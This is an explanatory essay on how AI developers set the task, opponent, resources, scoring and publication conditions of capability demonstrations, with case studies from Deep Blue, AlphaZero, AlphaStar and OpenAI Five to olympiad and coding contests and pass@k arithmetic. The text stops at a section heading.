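# Who controls the conditions when AI developers stage capability demonstrations

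## What a capability demonstration is and which conditions someone must set

A capability demonstration is a public event or announcement that shows what an AI system can do, usually by comparing it with a human expert or the standard of a human contest. The system may play a board game against a champion, sit an olympiad paper or enter a programming competition. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) recounts the argument that followed over the marking and the timing.

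The meaning of a capability demonstration's result depends on conditions that someone must set: which problems the system faces, how much computing power it may use, and who marks the answers. The developer often sets many of these conditions itself, and it also gains if the result is good.

### Benchmark scores and safety evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring rule. Developers report dozens of benchmark scores when they release a model, and many models answer the same questions. A demonstration is more often a single event that compares an AI system with humans, and it reaches people who never read benchmark scores.

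Routine benchmark scores also depend on test conditions that readers seldom learn. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 reported results and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside party had reported results; the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers supplied none. Still, a benchmark's questions and scoring rule are the same for everyone who uses it, while in a demonstration the developer may choose even those.

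A safety evaluation tests whether a system is dangerous, for instance whether it could help a novice break into a company's network. It may test the same skill as a demonstration, but the developer would like to see a different result. Developers are tempted to try very hard in a hacking contest, where a high score brings good publicity, and to try too little in a safety evaluation, where a high score may bring restrictions and delay. Outsiders also report on safety more often. Reuel and colleagues found that the developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out tasks over many steps, and for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks.

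### The seven conditions

Suppose a company announces that its system has beaten the national crossword champion. Seven conditions fix what that sentence means.

| Condition | What someone must decide | A different choice, and what is left of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which problems the system faces and who picks them | The company picks puzzles from a newspaper whose archive it used in training: the system can solve a kind of puzzle it has practised. |
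| Opponent or baseline | Whom or what the system has to beat | The champion retired ten years ago: the system beats a strong solver who is out of practice. |
| System version | Which model takes the test, with which settings | A special build plays, and a smaller one goes on sale: customers cannot buy the winner. |
| Resources | Time, computing power, tools and number of attempts | The system may submit a thousand grids per puzzle and the champion one: the system needs to be right once in a thousand tries. |
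| Human help | What people do for the system before and during the test | An engineer rewrites the cryptic clues as plain definitions: the winner is an engineer with a system. |
| Scoring | What earns points and who awards them | Correct letters earn points, finished grids do not: the system can win without completing a puzzle. |
| Publication | What the company announces, when, and whether losses count | The company played five matches and announced the one it won: the system wins one match in five. |

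Some of these conditions have no neutral setting. For example, a person's effort and a data centre's can't be measured in the same unit, so there is no fair way to calculate how much computing power corresponds to four and a half hours of a student's time. Somebody has to choose a figure and tell the public what it was.

In July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that what current AI can achieve varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results. He compared this to a human olympiad team whose leader changes the format. The leader gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, allows textbooks and internet searches, lets the six students work together, steers them away from dead ends and submits only their best answers. If no answer is good enough, the leader quietly withdraws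 the team. The students still produce every solution, and the questions and marking scheme need not change in substance, yet a team that might not always reach bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these changes.

Mowshowitz accepted the objection but doubted that it changed much. He argued in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that nearly every high-school student would still score zero with most of those aids, so the details matter mainly for comparing one model with another. That seems right for a result that is startling under any conditions. It is less reassuring when the claim is itself a comparison, such as "better than the champion" or "ahead of our rival", as it is in most demonstrations.

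Organisers can write the conditions down beforehand. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, opened a separate track for AI models in 2026. IOAI (2026) gave each model six hours for three problems, allowed at most 50 submissions per problem, and scored every entry in the same fixed environment. People could start a run but could not correct or improve the answers. Entrants had to declare whether the model used the internet, search tools, several cooperating agents or human-written prompts, and the organisers expected them to publish what the run cost.

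### Conflict of interest

In a capability demonstration, a party has a conflict of interest if it sets or judges the conditions and gains from a particular result. Medicine has long used the idea. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined it in 2009 as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For a researcher, the primary interest is sound research. Secondary interests include money, promotion and recognition, and most of them are legitimate within limits.

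Under this definition, the conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so having one doesn't imply that a person is dishonest. The committee added that people can be influenced without knowing it.

People with a conflict of interest often ask others to look at their motives or the quality of their decisions instead of their position. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that many of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, or cannot do so until after the damage. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side. Both answers apply to AI. A reader cannot rerun a test on an internal model, meaning one the developer has not released, and the choice of a time limit or an opponent is often a close call. The comparison is imperfect because the committee was writing about professionals with recognised duties to patients and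 to science, and a company announcing a product has no such professional code. The risk is still the same, because the company both chooses the test conditions and profits from the result.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Everyone who wrote *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business AI systems, works for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. The paper ranks eleven products from other companies, some of them competitors. It discloses all this, leaves out Iterate.ai's internal results and acknowledges that readers cannot check a private set of questions. None of this is grounds for calling the authors dishonest, but a buyer would still be wise to want the same test from someone with no product to sell.

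### What developers gain, and why they test in-house

Investors and customers mostly cannot measure a model's ability themselves, but they understand a victory over a champion. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, describes a strong commercial incentive to overstate what products can do. It objects to using mathematics as advertising and to issuing press releases "on market timelines", before mathematicians have had time to evaluate the work. The declaration comes from mathematicians defending their own discipline, so it is better evidence of how the field sees the incentive than of its size.

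Good results also help with hiring, since researchers like to work where striking results are produced. When OpenAI announced its olympiad score, it said it was proud to have many former contestants on its staff. Developers also benefit from announcing first. Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI got most of the attention in 2025 just by announcing before Google DeepMind.

Firms in many industries test their own products or pay others to do it. The economist Tamar Oostrom (2024) points out in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* that carmakers run fuel-economy tests and sunscreen makers pay laboratories to test their lotions. AI developers have reasons to test their own systems besides making them look good. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and every outsider who handles it adds a chance of a leak. Long runs on many machines are expensive, and even IOAI, which sets the problems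 and scores the entries, leaves each organisation to run its own model at its own expense. The people who built a system also know best how to operate it, and an outsider who sets it up badly will underrate it.

Regulators can order an evaluation, but they too rarely know a subject well enough to design one, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). The paper also argues that a developer cannot credibly evaluate its own product, however carefully it works, just as a company cannot audit its own accounts. The paper proposes its own evaluation method, which gives its authors some interest in that conclusion, but the comparison with auditing does not depend on that method.

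Developers create part of the need for in-house testing because they decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) notes in a survey of earlier work that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. Several providers' contracts restrict benchmarking altogether, according to *IBIB*. Developers' methods can also stay secret long after they announce a result. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but a peer-reviewed journal did not publish the methods until more than a year later, Scientific American reported in 2026.

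### How far a sponsor's interest shifts results in medicine

Medical researchers have measured what happens when the maker of a product pays for the test. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors, and it pools the comparisons where possible.

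The reviewers found that industry-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (risk ratio, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If 50 in 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Favourable overall conclusions were 1.34 times as common in sponsored studies (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence moderate for results and low for conclusions. In six papers that compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others.

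The reviewers found that sponsored studies did as well as others on the usual checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and more often had satisfactory blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). A reader using the standard checklist would therefore have missed the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways the reviewers thought bias could enter: the framing of the question, the design, the conduct and analysis of the study, selective reporting and "spin". Most of these correspond to one of the seven conditions. For instance, framing the question resembles choosing the task, and selective reporting falls under publication.

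Clinical trials also offer a parallel for scoring. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) traced the advantage of for-profit trials mainly to surrogate endpoints, stand-in measures such as a blood value instead of survival. The pattern of results favouring sponsors has continued since Cochrane's search ended in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and about 80% of those with mixed funding.

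In all these comparisons, company-sponsored trials may have had better results simply because companies sponsored trials of better drugs. Oostrom avoided this problem by finding psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Wyeth, Effexor's maker, but in one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

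Most of that gap came from selective publication. Trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials. Trial length, dosage and the mix of patients explained little. But the method holds the drugs and the outcome measure constant, so it does not measure what a sponsor gains by choosing a weak comparison drug or a convenient outcome. Selective publication therefore explains most of the gap that remains once those choices are fixed. Oostrom found separately that companies do choose weaker comparison drugs.

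The figures from drug trials do not transfer to AI, and how much of the rest applies is a matter of judgement. Drug trials measure noisy outcomes in groups of patients, whereas a chess game has a winner and a proof is either valid or not, which leaves less room for a generous reading of the data. But drug companies work under regulators, trial registers and settled conventions about outcomes, and an AI company can stage a demonstration without any of these. An AI version of Oostrom's study would need many tests of the same model on the same task, some run by the developer and some by others, and outsiders cannot test internal models. The nearest figure is for benchmarks, where Reuel and colleagues found gaps above their 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement. That figure reflects the size of the gaps but not their direction, so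 it cannot show that developers inflate their scores.

The mechanisms apply to AI demonstrations better than the numbers do. Choosing a weak comparator and not reporting failures require only control over the conditions and a reason to prefer one result, and AI developers often have both. Readers can reasonably ask who chose the comparator and how many other runs there were, but the Cochrane review does not justify discounting every developer's result by a quarter.

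### A correct output and a truthful account of it

People who doubt a demonstration tend to conflate whether the output is correct with whether the system produced it under the stated conditions. A correct output might be a valid proof, a program that passes its tests, or a game won with legal moves.

Anyone with the skill can check whether a result is correct from the output alone. If a mathematical proof is written in a suitable formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step, regardless of who or what wrote it. Establishing how the result was produced takes other evidence, because a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it, how long the computers ran or whether an engineer supplied the key idea. In 2025, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of Google DeepMind's solutions. He also said that the organisation "cannot validate the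 methods" behind AI results, including the computing power, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce them, as the mathematician Emily Riehl reports in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

A developer may describe its procedure honestly but publish a flawed proof, or publish a correct proof with a misleading account of how it was produced. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs just the proof, but one who wants to know what the system can do, and would do again on a new problem, also needs the account of the conditions.

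In IOAI's 2026 track, every model receives a percentile for its answers, and the ranking table separately marks the entries whose process the jury has verified. Medals go only to models that the public can use and whose results the jury can reproduce, so an internal model could get the best score without receiving a medal.

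## Choosing the opponent, the rules and the hardware in game matches

Until the late 2010s, developers staged their best-known capability demonstrations as games. Both sides accept who won a game, so people who dispute a match argue about its terms: who the opponent was, how much time each side had, what hardware the program ran on, and how much each side knew about the other.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

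Deep Blue was an IBM chess computer that could examine about 200 million positions a second. In February 1996 it lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2. In May 1997 an upgraded version won the rematch 3½–2½, the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions.

IBM built one of the contestants, hosted the match in a Manhattan office tower and put up the $1.1 million in prize money. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an essay for Time magazine later that month, Kasparov described the company as "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor of the event". The word "arbitrator" was not quite fair, since a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, officiated. But the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that IBM paid the officials. They did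 not doubt anyone's integrity, and they noted that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

IBM had a lot to gain. It estimated that it received free publicity worth over $250 million from the 1996 match, which it lost, and $500 million from the 1997 match.

The terms also affected how Kasparov could prepare. Anyone could study his games, but IBM prepared Deep Blue in private and refused to show him its games. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on the program since August 1996, and several other grandmasters had tested it. The rules let the team change the program between games, so a weakness Kasparov found in one game might be gone by the next. In 1996 he had lost the first game, studied how the machine played, and won three of the remaining five. In 1997 he fell back on the conventional wisdom about playing computers, which was to play slowly,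 avoid early confrontation and wait for a positional mistake. By his own account, this worked only in the first game.

Kasparov wrote that accepting the conditions was his own fault. Schaeffer and Plaat largely blamed the loss on his preparation. He chose openings he rarely played, and in the last game he made a well-known opening blunder on the seventh move. IBM's terms help to explain why he was guessing about his opponent, but they did not cause that blunder.

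Schaeffer and Plaat congratulated the Deep Blue team but denied that the match had shown a computer to be better than the best humans. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. IBM had also "bought the right to play Kasparov", whereas a human challenger had to win qualifying matches. Other grandmasters, such as Anatoly Karpov with his positional style, might have given the machine more trouble.

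### The logs and the refused rematch

In the second game, Deep Blue could have won material but instead played a quiet bishop move that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov could not believe a computer had chosen it and suggested that a human had intervened. IBM denied this. Kasparov asked for the machine's logs, which recorded the moves it had considered, the value it gave each one and the time it took.

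Schaeffer and Plaat had an ordinary explanation for the bishop move. Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move, but it spent roughly fifteen on this one. Its first choice was a queen move that won material. Searching deeper lowered the value of that move because Kasparov would get compensation, while the bishop move kept the gains without that drawback. Later in the game the machine made an error that would have let Kasparov force a draw, but he resigned without seeing it. He found it suspicious that one player could be so subtle and then so careless. To the programmers, both moves looked like the result of a search deep enough to find the point of the bishop move but slightly too shallow to find the draw.

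IBM could have tested this explanation in public at once. The day before the last game, it had agreed to give a copy of the logs to a neutral party, according to a news report from the end of the match, available online as *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*. After the match, it said it would not release them to Kasparov or the public. IBM published logs only after it had decommissioned the machine, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*.

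The published logs support IBM's side. *Komodo 8*, by the chess writer Albert Silver (2015), examines those for the fifth game, including the search behind 11...h5, a pawn move that Kasparov had also taken as a sign of human help. The program ranked the pawn move first early in the search, then switched to castling. When it looked one step deeper, castling fell to −0.15 of a pawn and the pawn move scored −0.05. The program switched back after about two and a half minutes and played the pawn move when its time ran out, at 178 seconds. On move 29, it switched between four candidates before picking a bad one that should have lost the game, an error that a strong human helper is unlikely to have allowed.

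Silver also checked the disputed sequence from the second game. In *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015) he reported that the leading chess programs of the day all began it as Deep Blue had. This shows that computers can find the idea, but not that Deep Blue found it in 1997. The evidence for that is the log, which IBM alone controlled. In the comments under the article, a reader signing as Joel Benjamin wrote that IBM had just been indifferent about the logs, because only conspiracy theorists cared about them. Another reader replied that IBM could have edited them before printing. There is no sign that it did. But giving a neutral party a copy after each game would have removed the suspicion, and IBM's own copy, published long afterwards, cannot fully remove it.

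Kasparov asked for a rematch of ten games over twenty days, organised by someone other than IBM. He also wanted to see, in advance, the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent with his representative present. The Deep Blue team would not commit to it. "There are a lot of great chess players," the IBM scientist Joe Hoane told reporters, according to Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*. A commenter signing as Benjamin said IBM had nothing to gain from another match. That is probably true, and it doesn't necessarily mean that IBM had anything to hide. But the winner decided when the testing stopped, with Deep Blue one point ahead after six games.

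### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The next famous chess demonstration was between two programs. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, a free program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. DeepMind ran both programs, so it had to choose Stockfish's settings as well as AlphaZero's.

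*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, with one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with 1 GB of hash memory, and AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four of Google's own AI chips. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. According to the paper, the settings were chosen to correspond to computer chess tournament conditions.

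Chess programmers disagreed, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. One objection concerned the size of the hash memory, where a chess program stores positions it has analysed so that it need not analyse them again when a different order of moves leads to them. At the paper's figure of 70 million positions a second, Stockfish examines about 4.2 billion in a minute. Each entry takes roughly ten bytes, so 1 GB holds only about 100 million, and the program keeps overwriting results it could have reused. This slows the search but does not prevent it, and a small hash memory alone seems unlikely to account for 28 losses and no wins.

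The fixed minute per move may have mattered more. In a tournament, a program has a set amount of time for the whole game and can take longer over some moves than others. Deep Blue found its famous bishop move by taking five times as long as usual. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it recognise when a move deserved extra time, but it couldn't use that ability with one minute for every move.

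Critics also complained that Stockfish 8 was about a year old and played without an opening book, a library of prepared first moves. DeepMind partly answered them by running further matches of 100 games from each of the twelve most popular human openings, and AlphaZero won these convincingly too.

There is no fair way to match the two programs' hardware, because the comparison depends on what is counted. Stockfish examined nearly 900 times as many positions per second as AlphaZero, which examined about 80,000, but AlphaZero's chips performed far more arithmetic operations. Supporters of either program could therefore choose a measure by which it was at a disadvantage.

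### What the score is worth in rating points

Chess players compare strength on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

s = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Solving for the gap gives

d = 400 · log10(s / (1 − s)).

In 2017 AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match, which gives it 28 + 72/2 = 64 points and a score s of 0.64. Then s/(1 − s) is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.25, and multiplying by 400 gives an Elo gap of 100 points. The same calculation works for the other results in the paper.

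| AlphaZero's match | Won, drawn, lost | Score per game | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess against Stockfish, all games | 28, 72, 0 | 0.64 | 100 |
| The 50 chess games with White | 25, 25, 0 | 0.75 | 191 |
| The 50 chess games with Black | 3, 47, 0 | 0.53 | 21 |
| Shogi against Elmo | 90, 2, 8 | 0.91 | 402 |
| Go against AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 60, 0, 40 | 0.60 | 70 |

The chess figure averages two very different results. AlphaZero beat Stockfish by a wide margin when it played White but was barely ahead when it played Black. Each program had White 50 times, so the split was fair. Still, moving first changed the apparent gap by 170 Elo points, which is a useful comparison when judging arguments about memory and time controls.

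Chance also affects these estimates. If the 100 games were independent, the 95% range around the 100-point gap would be about 68 to 134. The true range is wider because the games were not all independent. Of the ten that DeepMind published, two reach the same position after White's sixteenth move, and a third shares that path up to White's eleventh. For Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6, the formula gives a 58-point lead over Kasparov, but with so few games the rough range runs from 140 points behind him to 310 ahead.

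The Go result also depended on which version DeepMind picked as the opponent. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing AI, says that AlphaZero "slightly outperforms AlphaGo Zero". The AlphaGo Zero in the 2017 match had trained for three days, and DeepMind had already trained another version for far longer. In shogi, DeepMind switched off Elmo's entering-king rule, under which a player can win by bringing the king safely into the enemy camp. The much-quoted finding that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training comes from games at one second per move, and the training used 5,000 of Google's chips to generate practice games.

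### The 2018 rematch and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind answered the critics in 2018 with a second, much longer match, and published the results in Science. Stockfish now had more hash memory and a tournament clock, so it could spend less time on easy moves and more on hard ones. AlphaZero won again, with far more wins than losses, but its lead in rating points was smaller than in 2017.

The clock, the memory and Stockfish's hardware all changed between the two matches, so the drop does not show how much the earlier handicaps had hurt Stockfish. Longer thinking also makes draws more common among strong programs, which pulls the score towards one half and shrinks the measured gap even if neither side has improved. But Silver and colleagues had found in 2017 that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which should have widened the gap. To measure the effect of the small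 hash table, someone would have to replay the 2017 match with a bigger table and everything else the same. Outsiders could not do this, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero.

Outsiders could not run AlphaZero, so volunteers used its published method to write Leela Chess Zero, a free program that anyone can run. They entered it in tournaments that neither they nor DeepMind organised. The organisers fixed the hardware, the clock and the starting positions for every entrant, and each program's developers supplied the version and settings they thought best. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019. Stockfish regained the title later that year, and its programmers added a neural network of their own in 2020.

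Leela's record shows more conclusively than either of DeepMind's matches that a program that teaches itself chess can compete with the best conventional program under conditions neither side has set. Because Leela is a different program with different training, its record does not show how far AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish in December 2017.

### AlphaStar and the interface

In board games both players see the same board and make one move at a time. Video games add another condition, the interface, which determines what the program can see and how fast it can act. DeepMind faced this issue in January 2019 with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time.

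DeepMind presented recordings of AlphaStar beating two professional players without losing a game. Viewers soon raised two objections. Human players see only the part of the map their camera shows and have to keep moving the camera, but AlphaStar saw every visible part of the map at once. AlphaStar could also issue very fast and precise commands during battles, when they matter most, although it averaged no more actions per minute than professionals. DeepMind wanted to show strategy, but a player with those advantages can win through control of individual units without having a better strategy.

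For a live game at the same event, DeepMind used a version of AlphaStar that had to move the in-game camera to see different parts of the map, and the professional beat it. The loss fits the objection, but it was a single game against a newly trained version, and the professional had already played several games against other versions of AlphaStar. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from the wide view.

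DeepMind ran a better test later in 2019, when it entered AlphaStar, with a camera view and tighter limits on its actions, on the game's public ranking ladder, where opponents did not know that they were playing a machine. It reached grandmaster level, the top league, as *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes in its review of earlier systems. The developer does not pick the opponents on a ladder, and the rating rests on many games. Anonymity also spares human players the pressure that Kasparov complained about, but players who don't know that they are facing a machine won't prepare for it or look for its weaknesses.

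### OpenAI Five and the shortened list of heroes

OpenAI's project of the same years used Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls one character, or hero. The full game has more than a hundred heroes, but OpenAI Five could play only 17. OpenAI also simplified some rules, for instance by barring certain items. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the 17-hero pool as the system's major limitation. That paper comes from a project that aimed to play with a larger pool, so its researchers had a reason to stress the point, but OpenAI's own paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also lists the small pool among the system's primary limitations.

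Choosing heroes is a large part of professional Dota, because a good team picks combinations that its opponents have not prepared for. If no hero appears twice, two teams can pick from a pool of 17 heroes in about 4.9 million ways, compared with about 415 trillion for a pool of 80. A human team limited to 17 heroes loses most of its chances to pick an unexpected combination, and much of what it has learned about the rest of the game becomes useless.

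OpenAI tested how much a larger hero pool would slow training and found that early training with 80 heroes ran only about 20% slower than with 17. This suggests that the limit had more to do with the extra training needed than with a basic inability to handle more heroes. However, the test covered only early training, and OpenAI scored every version in games with the same five heroes, so it does not show how a system trained with 80 heroes would have done against professionals who could pick freely.

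Results varied over time and with the kind of opponent. In 2018, OpenAI Five lost to professional teams at The International, the game's main championship. The developers were still adjusting its training, and they captioned a chart of one training setting from that period "This is what happens when humans under time pressure choose hyperparameters." In 2019, the system beat OG, the reigning champions, under the restricted rules.

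OpenAI then let the public play the system, which IBM had declined to do. For a few days anyone could play it online, still with the same 17 heroes. It won almost every game, but a few teams found ways of beating it more than once. Those teams were weaker than OG, but they could play repeatedly against an opponent that did not change, while OG had only a short match. The public trial therefore tested whether people can learn to beat the system, which a staged match does not settle.

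### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in Seoul in March 2016. The match caused far less argument than Deep Blue's victory, although Google's position was much like IBM's had been. Google owned the machine, staged the event, put up the prize and gained a great deal of publicity from winning.

The terms of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol gave less reason for suspicion. The players used ordinary Go rules and time limits that both sides had agreed on and announced beforehand, and the whole match was broadcast live with expert commentary. Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo responded badly to an unexpected move. Because the games were public, viewers saw this failure as it happened, and DeepMind could not leave it out of the announcement.

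Lee did share one of Kasparov's disadvantages, because he could not study the version of the program he would play. He could study AlphaGo's wins over the European champion, Fan Hui, in a private match in 2015, but the program had improved a great deal before the match in Seoul. Lee had expected to win easily. Agreed rules and live broadcasts do not help a player judge the strength of a version that nobody outside the company has seen.

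### Kaggle Game Arena

Since 2025 Google has also run a standing competition, Kaggle Game Arena, in which AI models from different companies play games against each other. Google owns Kaggle, and Google DeepMind helped to set up the arena. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, a post from early 2026, calls it "an independent, public benchmarking platform". The arena is public, but whether it is independent depends on how much it matters that Google controls the conditions while its own models compete.

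The first event was a chess tournament in August 2025. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* lists the eight entrants: two models each from Google and OpenAI, and one each from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These were general-purpose language models. They received the position as text and had no tools, such as a chess engine, and no help checking whether a move was legal. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes a knockout in which each match had up to four games and the first model to reach 2½ points went through. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by 4–0.

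A knockout with matches this short is entertaining, but it has too few games to measure playing strength well. The six-game match between Deep Blue and Kasparov had the same problem. Kaggle addressed it by publishing a separate rating list, for which every pair of models played more than 40 times.

The arena has other safeguards that the older matches lacked. In a description that a user reposted in the forum thread *Chess Discussions*, Kaggle promised to live-stream the games, make them replayable and run them on its own computers. Every model plays through a harness, the code that describes the position to the model, collects its answer and enforces the rules. Kaggle has made these harnesses public, so a company that suspects unfair treatment can inspect the code and the games, which neither Kasparov nor Stockfish's programmers could do.

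In early 2026 Google added two games to its AI game rankings: Werewolf, a party game in which players try to spot liars in conversation, and heads-up poker, which it launched with a tournament. The Werewolf table also lists each model's average cost per game, so readers can see how much was spent on computing. By then Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in every ranking, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

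Neither Google's defeat in 2025 nor its success in 2026 is enough to establish whether the arena is fair. Gemini 3 may simply have been the best model at these games that winter. But Google still chooses the games, the harnesses, the models and the dates. In its launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, it promised to keep adding new games, models and harnesses. A company that plans the next game knows about it before its rivals do and could train for it. Open code and replays would not reveal such training, because they show only what happens once the games begin.

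The StarSkirmish benchmark suggests how much such choices can matter. It gives language models one hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. In September 2026, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) ran every model in the same harness at "high" reasoning effort, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first. In October, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) let each model use its own company's harness, with nearly all of them at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra came clearly first, and Opus 5.5 fell to a three-way tie for third.

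Either arrangement is defensible. A common harness treats all models alike but may suit some better than others, and a company's own harness shows what its customers would get. As with AlphaZero's two matches, the change in the ranking has no single cause, because the harness, effort level, scoring and some of the entrants all changed between the two versions. The results also depend on the choice of opponents. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people.

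## Counting attempts and computing power in coding contests

In a programming contest, an automatic judge runs each submitted program on hidden test data and reports whether it passes, which leaves little room for argument about the scoring. But the verdict doesn't show how many programs a system wrote before it submitted one, or how many computers it ran on. A developer can often raise its system's score by increasing both, without improving the underlying model.

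AI developers have mostly used three contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students, who work alone on six problems over two days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, and contestants can earn some of them by solving easier versions called subtasks. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and a program earns nothing unless it passes every test. About a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers meet in Japan for the AtCoder World Tour Finals.

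### How more attempts raise a score

The usual measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. It fails once with probability 0.9, and it fails 50 independent attempts in a row with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.005. So it has a 99.5% chance of solving the problem at least once. In general, if p is the chance of success per attempt,

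pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice nobody knows p and researchers have to estimate it. The standard method comes from OpenAI's paper on its coding model Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The researcher generates n programs for a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that are all wrong, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen programs are all wrong. The researcher then averages the result over all problems.

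Suppose a model writes ten programs, one of them is correct, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 126 ways to choose five from the nine wrong ones, so the second formula gives an estimate of 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the first formula gives 41%. Both estimates are rough with so few programs, but the second formula's errors cancel out over many repetitions, while using the observed rate in the first formula gives estimates that are too low on average.

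Pass@k assumes that each program is an independent draw from the model and that n is reasonably large compared with k, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), which criticises misuses of the measure. The 99.5% figure also assumes that the model has a 10% chance of solving each problem. If it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, its average is 10% whether it gets one attempt or fifty.

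Someone or something must also identify the correct program among the wrong ones. A contest's judge can do this because it tests every submission. A customer who receives fifty programs, one of which works, may have no similar way to test them.

Contests limit or penalise submissions, but they generally can't see how many programs a system generates privately. An attempt budget may refer to either the number of answers a system may produce or the number it may submit before one counts. These numbers can differ enormously. DeepMind's AlphaCode systems generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and submitted ten of them.

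### What OpenAI measured at the 2024 informatics olympiad

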